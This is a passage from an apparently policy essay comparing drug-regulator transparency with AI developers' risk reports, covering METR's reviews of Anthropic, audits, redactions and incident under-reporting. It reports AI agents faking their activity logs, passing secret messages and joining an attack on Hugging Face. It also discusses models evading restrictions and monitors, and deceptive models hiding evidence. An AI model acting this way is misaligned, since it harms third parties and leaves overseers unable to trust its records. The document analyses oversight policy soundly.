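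But export controls are a poor substitute for a drug regulator's powers. They govern who may receive a technology and give the department no authority over the accuracy of a system card. The FDA has to describe its new safety information to the company, consider a rebuttal and allow an appeal, whereas the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. A threat of withdrawal might persuade a developer to publish a more candid card, but the public would have no way of knowing that the government had asked for one, or what officials had found.

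### What METR's reviews found

So far, METR has done most of the published work comparing AI companies' private evidence with their public claims. It is a nonprofit with no legal powers, and it sees what the companies agree to show it.

Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged then that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it presented its evidence clearly on the whole. According to METR's full review (2026), that copy included five passages missing from the public version.

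METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One section considered the danger that AI would automate AI research, which could make models more capable faster than anyone could make them safe. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions.

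That same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, and it stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

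This is the closest AI equivalent to a drug regulator's position, because one outside body wrote both the private reports and the public one. But the private reports went to the companies, which already had most of the information, and any company could have declined to take part.

### The August risk report and the November assessment

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied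 a factor of 1.97.

The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was still below the threshold, but the private version left open the possibility that it was not.

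METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This discrepancy is much milder than the ones over paroxetine or rofecoxib, and almost certainly would not violate SB 53, because the central estimate was below two. A reader could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and only someone with the private version could have known it was wrong.

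METR published that review on 5 November, 83 days after the risk report, together with a broader assessment. For the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

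*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data METR received, which included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the main estimate of the speedup was 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic system card had put the figure at about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised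 it to 1.9. A card that covers only released models can therefore be out of date when it is published.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

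Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify, but defended them, saying the information had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their research. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, though he also backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

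In its first filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny, or the legal risks of selling shares, may have prompted the change, but Anthropic could have reached that view on its own.

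The companies' power over METR's text has varied a good deal from one project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editing the report |
| Summary for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card (September) | Review and edit METR's draft, subject to METR's approval of the final text |
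| Review of the August report's section on misalignment (October) | Redact any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of research acceleration (November) | Redact any non-public information |

The system card is the most awkward of these, because readers may think an outside evaluator's summary is wholly independent. METR (2026) disclosed on its own website that Anthropic had been able to edit the text. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Still, a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may write more cautiously.

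Anthropic also has internal checks. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

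### How strong is the incentive to mislead?

All of this matters less if developers have little reason to mislead anyone, as Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on internal deployments. They point out that the published safety framework and the written record could expose a false claim, and that a company benefits from finding worrying uses of its models early, before those uses cause an accident or lead regulators to intervene.

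Anthropic's August report provides some support for this. The company disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed a model it had no plans to release. A company that cared only about looking safe would have left these facts out. However, this is one company, and outsiders see only the embarrassing facts a developer chooses to publish.

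Drug companies faced the same deterrents and stronger ones, since leaving data out of a periodic report was a crime. GSK still left out data on rosiglitazone, and it had a new chief executive when it pleaded guilty years later. The people who decide what goes into a report may therefore have left before the company is punished.

A rough calculation shows what deterrence depends on. Let *G* be what a company gains by misleading the public, *p* the chance that it gets caught, *F* the fine, and *L* its other losses if caught, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Misleading people doesn't pay if:

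*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*

Suppose an honest system card would delay a release and cost the developer $100 million, while a misleading one would have a 10% chance of being discovered. To deter the developer, the fine and other losses from discovery would have to total more than $1 billion. The other losses would therefore have to exceed $999 million with California's $1 million fine, or $400 million with a European fine of $600 million.

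A large developer could well lose this much, especially if it has shareholders. Merck agreed in 2016 to pay $830 million to settle claims that it had misled investors about rofecoxib. So Charnock and colleagues are right that a written record can hurt a company. But *p* is the weak point, since a false record is dangerous only if someone can compare it with the facts.

Their proposal also gives companies a respectable way to be vague. They recognise that disclosing how much freedom models have inside a company could attract scrutiny, and suggest that high-level public summaries can limit the damage to the company's reputation. A company can also mislead the public without lying. Merck defended the method that had made the difference in deaths on rofecoxib look smaller, and Roche apparently did not intend to deceive anyone when it left reports unassessed. Fines for false statements would do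 little about either problem, but someone who could see the underlying records might have noticed both.

### Evaluators inside the company

Detection is more likely if outsiders can examine the evidence directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, usually in the developer's own offices. The evaluators could read logs, question staff and test whether the monitoring works. In the example above, they could examine the 200 tasks that the software flagged and a sample of those it did not.

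Two early trials show that outside review is promising but limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

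The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but not findings that were merely unflattering. The evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer did not fix would go to its board, and eventually to a government body.

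Developers have reasons to be wary of evaluators with an employee's access, who will come across trade secrets, some by accident, and may find misconduct that leads to a lawsuit. Hosting evaluators also takes up staff time. The paper suggests supervising them, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

For the public, the main weakness is that developers choose whether to let evaluators in. FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter a drug company's premises, while a developer could end an embedded assessment after a bad report. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. A developer could make its promise to admit evaluators harder to break by writing it into its safety framework, which California can then enforce.

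### Reviewing the redactions

A cheaper option is to have someone outside the company compare the full and public versions and report whether the cuts change a reader's overall impression. METR has already done this on a small scale. SB 53 would make routine comparisons fairly easy, because developers must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

A redaction review only catches material that a company wrote down and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. It still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A redaction review also would not have caught GSK's missing rosiglitazone studies, because they were never in the reports.

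METR can tell readers that a redaction matters, but it can't overrule the company. The FDA and the EMA decide for themselves what to withhold from their drug files. Giving an AI regulator the same power would stop a company from withholding embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret. But an official may not recognise a detail that would help a competitor or an attacker, and nobody can take back a detail once it is public.

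### Audits

An auditor would check the developer's claims against its records and practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now even a good audit could miss a determined attempt to mislead.

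Under the proposal, the public might see a summary or a redacted report, while the board and in some cases the regulator would get the full version. The regulator would then have a private document that the developer had not written, which California's regulator lacks today. California dropped its plan for mandatory audits, but Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

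Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who may then go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron scandal. There are few qualified auditors, and a rush to hire them could lead to many superficial audits.

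An audit can also go out of date within weeks if the developer changes its model or software. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This would improve on the system card, which a developer can leave uncorrected when it learns something new about an old model.

### A public summary written by the regulator

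The regulator could also write a public document itself. The EMA sets a good precedent in Europe by publishing its own assessment of each centrally approved medicine, with an overview in plain language. The company can ask the agency to remove commercial secrets but does not write the text.

For AI, the office that receives the internal-use summaries could publish a page on each large developer. The page might report how many tasks the developer's internal models carried out, what share of those tasks the company monitored, and how often staff confirmed that a model had tried to get around a restriction. The developer would have a few weeks before publication to point out errors and secrets. In the United States, this would avoid much of the constitutional problem, because the government would be publishing its own words instead of telling the company what to say.

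The state would need the numbers, which SB 53 does not require developers to supply, and staff who could understand them. New York's office has only just begun to hire. Companies that expected publication might put less in their private reports, so the law would have to specify what those reports must contain. Readers might also mistake an official summary for official approval of the model.

A regulator can be slow or overcautious too. The FDA, for example, had GSK's analysis of rosiglitazone for nine months without warning the public. A law could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each summary and letting outside evaluators publish their findings without waiting for the summary.

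## Whether the reasons for secrecy are the same

A regulator that wrote its own public summary of an AI developer's risks would still have to decide what to leave out, as drug regulators have done for decades. AI developers mostly want secrecy for the same reasons as drug companies: to protect people's privacy and their own trade secrets, to stop the public from misreading the evidence, and to be able to speak frankly. Publishing an AI system's weakness can also help an attacker, a reason for secrecy that hardly matters for medicines.

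### Patients and users

The woman with liver failure never agreed to have her medical history published. That is a good reason to conceal her identity, but a poor one to conceal the liver failure. Drug regulators therefore remove names and other identifying details, although a neighbour may still recognise a patient with a very rare disease from her age, sex and country.

Privacy matters less when an AI developer summarizes its own internal use of a model. If the model tries to get around restrictions 1,200 times while writing code for the developer, there may be no member of the public whom the summary could identify.

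Privacy matters more when the evidence comes from users' conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may also mention an employer, a home town and a sister's name, and finding all these details in free text is harder than deleting a name from a form. But a developer can still publish the number of such conversations and describe what went wrong.

### Trade secrets

A drug's manufacturer usually has a patent, which discloses the molecule and stops rivals from selling it for years. A competitor that reads about the arthritis drug's effect on the liver can't use that information to copy the drug. But it might learn something from the design of the trials, or use the data to get a copy approved in a country with weaker protection.

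AI developers rely much more on secrecy than drug companies do. A competitor could adopt an unpatented training method within weeks of reading about it. Charnock and colleagues add that disclosing the share of computing power a developer gives to its internal models would reveal its research strategy. If that share rose sharply, rivals might feel they had to speed up their own AI research, which could harm the public as well as the company.

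Some of these secrets don't need to last long. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could immediately tell regulators which family an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. The developer could also publish a relative measure of its computing use instead of the raw figures.

Sixteen AI companies accepted limits on commercial secrecy when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025). They promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Their test for public disclosure is similar to the one in EU law, where a strong enough public interest can outweigh a drug company's commercial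 interests. But the EMA and the courts apply the EU test, while the AI companies apply theirs to themselves.

The line between safety information and trade secrets is also harder to draw in AI. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that a method for making a model behave well may be both a safety measure and a valuable part of the product. A drug company can describe a side effect without explaining how it makes the pill, but the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment concerned how fast its research was progressing and why, so the safety finding and the commercial secret partly overlapped. The number of times a model evaded a restriction is much easier to separate from the method used to train the model.

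### The Tamiflu dispute

Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million on it. They hoped it would prevent complications and hospital admissions as well as shorten the illness. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten Roche trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this paper without seeing the other eight trials. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. They refused, and Roche then released only parts of the trial reports. The reviewers got more from the EMA, and in 2013 Roche agreed to provide the full reports.

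The resulting review, published in 2014, covered 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 days and caused more nausea and vomiting. The review found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

Experts still disagree about Tamiflu. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues analysed individual patients' data in a project that Roche had indirectly funded. Among adults who actually had influenza, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went into hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. A 2023 analysis of 15 trials by Ryan Hanula and colleagues found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. Experts can now argue about the trials themselves, which they could not do when governments were buying the drug.

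### Europe opens its trial reports

The EMA had begun to change its policy because of a dispute over different drugs. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked for trial reports on two anti-obesity medicines, and the agency refused, citing commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, criticised the refusal in 2010. Late that year the EMA adopted a policy of releasing documents on request, including clinical study reports, which are the detailed accounts of trials that companies submit to regulators. Under a second policy, adopted in 2014, the agency publishes many of these reports without a request.

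In the first year of publication, which began in October 2016, the EMA released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. Companies could propose redactions but had to justify them, and the agency rejected about three-quarters of the commercial ones. Only about one page in 10,000 was published with a commercial redaction.

Several companies went to court over the release of documents. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against two of them, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health. It held that there is no general presumption that reports like theirs are confidential, so a company has to explain specifically how disclosure would harm it.

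Publication takes a lot of work, however. The EMA suspended the second policy in 2018 while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines but did not resume wider publication until September 2023.

### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential, so the public relied on the company's account of them.

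In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given (14%), as Josh Morrison, head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the seven companies mentioned this publicly.

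In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 redacted complete response letters, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026). That September it began to publish new ones soon after sending them. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) reports that the agency often redacts manufacturing details heavily but leaves much more of its criticism of the clinical evidence visible. It does not redact the names of the company and the product.

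In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to change the policy. It argued that publication could cause "competitive harm" and "unjustified concerns" about drugs the agency might later approve, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*. The company also wanted notice before publication and a chance to respond. The FDA had been deciding the redactions alone, according to The FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*.

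The agency paused publication that month, confirmed the pause in July and resumed within days. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again. *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (BioCentury, 2026) reported that the health department had meanwhile planned to propose a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis.

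The main obstacle to publishing the letters may have been staff time rather than trade secrets. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, supported publication before he took the job but decided against it afterward. He later wrote that the problem "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", because staff would have to redact every letter. An AI office with a handful of employees would have the same problem.

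### Did the predicted commercial harm appear?

Companies have long predicted harm from openness. When the FDA first proposed publishing rejection letters in 2010, Bausch+Lomb warned that the letters could reveal how companies design their trials, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. GSK supported the idea as long as the agency protected details whose release would cause substantial competitive harm.

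There is little public evidence that this harm has occurred. The same companies still apply for approval in Europe, where the EMA publishes its decisions promptly, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. Investors and analysts broadly welcomed the FDA's letters, and Pharmaceutical Executive reports that smaller companies less experienced with regulation may benefit most, since they can learn from others' mistakes. A company's share price may fall when investors read why its drug failed, but that fall results from accurate information rather than the loss of a trade secret.

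This evidence is weaker than it looks because a company may never find out that a rival used its data. The FDA has also published letters for too short a time, and with too many interruptions, to show long-term effects. In addition, regulators kept most manufacturing details secret, so the European and American experience suggests that they can release a product's safety evidence without revealing how it is made. AI developers could likewise publish safety test results and incident counts, though some of their evidence would be harder to separate from details of how they build their models.

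### When the public misreads the evidence

Anyone can submit or search reports in VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system. In the 2000s a doctor named James Laidler reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report went into the database, and he agreed to its removal only after someone phoned him.

Misreading genuine reports does more damage. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a Covid-19 vaccine in the United States. The figure came from VAERS, to which health workers had to report any death after these vaccines, whatever the cause. At ordinary American death rates, about 17,000 of any 100 million people die each week. If a campaign vaccinates 100 million people, many of them old, thousands will die of other causes soon afterwards.

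VAERS was working properly at the same time. In April 2021, health officials recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of six reports of a rare clotting disorder among the nearly seven million people who had received it. Officials could have found those cases in a private database. But closing VAERS to the public would have stopped outside researchers from checking their work, and would probably have convinced many people that the government was hiding deaths.

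AI incident counts could mislead in a similar way. Suppose two developers' models each try to get around restrictions 1,200 times. One developer monitors every task and reports 1,200 attempts, while the other monitors 1% of tasks and reports 12. If a newspaper printed only the totals, the more careful developer would look a hundred times worse. Publishing the share of tasks monitored next to each count would help, whereas keeping both numbers secret would also protect the careless developer.

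### The antidepressant warnings

Even an accurate warning may do harm. In October 2004 the FDA told manufacturers to add a boxed warning to antidepressants about suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients, in which about 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. No patient died by suicide. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults.

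In a 2014 study in *The BMJ*, Christine Lu and colleagues used records from 11 American health plans to compare the second year after the warnings with projections from earlier trends.

| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 31% lower | 22% higher |
| Young adults | 24% lower | 34% higher |
| Other adults | 15% lower | No significant change |

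They treated these poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and concluded that the warnings and the heavy news coverage might have led to more attempts by discouraging treatment. They found no increase in suicide deaths.

Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael replied that the poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many attempts involve other drugs or methods and many poisonings are accidents. Other national data on young people showed no rise in suicide attempts over the same period.

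In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in youth suicides in the United States between 2003 and 2004, but critics pointed out that prescriptions did not fall much until after that rise. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the stronger studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced depression care and increased poisonings and suicide deaths. Most such studies compare trends across whole populations, so they can't show whether the young people harmed were the ones who had missed treatment.

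It is fairly clear that the warnings reduced treatment, but much less clear that they increased suicide attempts. If they did, the FDA should have worded or explained them differently, but that would not mean it should have kept the trial results secret. Doctors had been prescribing paroxetine to adolescents based on a misleading journal article, and they could not weigh a risk they didn't know about.

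### Would companies be franker in private?

Publicity may also stop companies from looking for problems. In June 2025 METR argued that developers who have to publish what they find about their internal practices may avoid examining those practices too closely, a concern that Charnock and colleagues share. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

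Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and finding the flaw early would save the developer $50 million. The test is worth $5 million on average, so the developer runs it. If publishing the flaw would cost $45 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the test is worth only $500,000 on average, less than it costs, and the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

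Drug companies have less freedom than AI developers to avoid bad news. Regulators require trials before approval, and doctors and patients report reactions whether or not the company wants to know. Drug companies do worry about speaking freely to the FDA. The lawyer Eva Temkin, a former FDA official, argued that publishing rejection letters may hinder discussion between companies and the agency, according to RAPS's *Expert*. But a company that wants approval has to answer the FDA's questions anyway. This argument for secrecy is stronger for AI, because a developer can choose many of its own tests.

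Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose several kinds of confidentiality:

- Governments would receive the most sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models.
- Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards.
- Only developers that contributed reports would receive other developers' reports.
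- Potentially embarrassing reports could omit the developer's name when they went to competitors, but a government able to protect the information would know who had sent them.

The proposal also includes legal protection for developers that report, and penalties for those that deliberately or negligently misreport.

Confidential reporting has worked in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

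The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and publishes many of the reports. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

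Drug and vaccine reporting systems protect people who report too, but they show the public more, as the survey by Gailmard and colleagues found.

| System | Protection from liability | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Health professionals who report voluntarily | Yes |
| VAERS | Manufacturers and health professionals | Yes |
| ASRS | People who report, who are also protected from FAA penalties | Anonymised reports only |

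All three offer some protection without hiding what happened. For AI, the closest equivalent to the aviation system would let an engineer report a near miss to a neutral body without fear of losing their job, which is very different from letting a company keep its own risk assessment private. Anonymity would also be harder to achieve than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess which company a report came from.

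Confidentiality can also protect bad practice. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want to disclose poor results from tests of their safeguards. They suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings private, which might make developers more willing to give them access. This might help a company that intends to fix the problem, but it would also protect one that doesn't, and the public could not tell which kind of company it was dealing with.

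The 2015 study of rejection letters shows how much companies may leave out when they decide what to publish. The law can weaken the incentive to avoid testing by requiring developers to run specific tests and to publish whether they ran them. In the example above, skipping the $1 million test would then be a public breach of the law. The developer could keep the details of a newly discovered flaw private for a limited time while fixing it.

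### Weaknesses that an attacker could use

Publishing the fact that a drug damages the liver lets doctors test patients' blood or prescribe something else, and it does not make the drug more dangerous. Drug files do contain a few dangerous details, such as how to defeat the tamper-resistant coating on an opioid pill, but the main safety findings are rarely among them. A description of a flaw in software or encryption, however, helps an attacker as much as it helps someone trying to fix the flaw, and the attacker may act first.

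On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Both teams had been testing unreleased models at the time. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed, but the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

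The companies restricted access to their findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. But they told people to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

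A weakness in widely used cryptography is a much better reason for secrecy than a drug company usually has. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and then publish the details, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Attackers may also have stored encrypted messages to read later, and a new system will not protect those copies.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when disclosure carried less risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details and outsiders could check them. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone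 can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check, since even a computer-verified proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Nobody outside a small group can check the December findings, and the official warnings were hard to reconcile. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the weaknesses "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent. Owners of bitcoin, which relies on one kind of mathematics that might be affected, could not tell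 whether to worry.

Secrecy may not last long either, and no one knows how much of a head start it gives defenders. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so others may find them too. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The security argument also applies to much less of an AI developer's file than it might seem to. It covers the method of an attack, the location of an unfixed flaw, and the design of a monitor that a model might learn to evade. It does not cover how many serious flaws a developer has found or fixed, unless those numbers would point an attacker to a target. Sending the details to a regulator also carries some risk, because it makes the regulator's files worth stealing. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send such information only to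 agencies that can protect it, and perhaps only to some of those.

The discovery dates are a harder case. They might help an attacker work out which model found the weaknesses, and so how difficult the weaknesses were to find. But they would also show whether the companies told the government promptly. A drug company has to give the regulator the equivalent date for every expedited report, and researchers used these dates to find that one report in ten was late.

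## Under-reporting of AI incidents and risks

The 94% under-reporting rate for drug reactions is not a sound estimate for AI incidents, because it comes from systems that depend on huge numbers of doctors and patients, any of whom may fail to notice a harm or report it. The legal duties to report AI incidents fall on a few companies, which have compliance lawyers and can keep detailed records of what their models do. Nobody has measured what share of incidents these companies report, so it could be almost all or almost none.

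Some of the causes of under-reporting may apply to AI, though. Doctors often don't suspect the drug, don't know what they are supposed to report, or see no point in reporting. An AI developer's staff may also miss an incident, decide that it doesn't qualify, or have reasons to keep quiet about it.

### Three steps from incident to report

An incident reaches a regulator only if someone detects it, recognises it as reportable and files a report. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents that a regulator would want to know about. Staff detect 50 of them, recognise 20 of those as reportable, and file 16 reports. The reporting fraction is:

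0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16

These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly diligent company could leave a regulator largely uninformed. The company files 80% of the reports it thinks it owes, yet the under-reporting rate is 84%. The calculation also shows which improvements would help most.

| Change | Reporting fraction |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Staff file every report they think they owe | 20% |
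| Staff detect every incident | 32% |
| Staff recognise every detected incident as reportable | 40% |

Harsher penalties for failing to file would therefore do little to improve reporting by this company.

The fraction of incidents reported may also differ between minor and serious ones. In the French study of kidney injuries, severe cases were more likely than mild ones to reach the database. With AI, some of the most serious incidents may be the hardest to detect, because a model that deceives its developer may also hide the evidence.

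### Detecting an incident

An AI developer can log everything its models do, but the logs are useful only if they are accurate and someone checks them. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs around the time of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

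KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in a system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

Automated monitors miss ordinary failures too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services running generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study could count only incidents that somebody noticed, so the monitors' true miss rate was probably higher.

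Incidents are harder to detect once a model is on the market. A developer may have a record of a chatbot telling someone to stop taking a medicine, but not of what happened to that person afterwards. If another company has built the model into its own product, the evidence may be split between the two, and neither may see enough to recognise a problem.

### What counts as an incident

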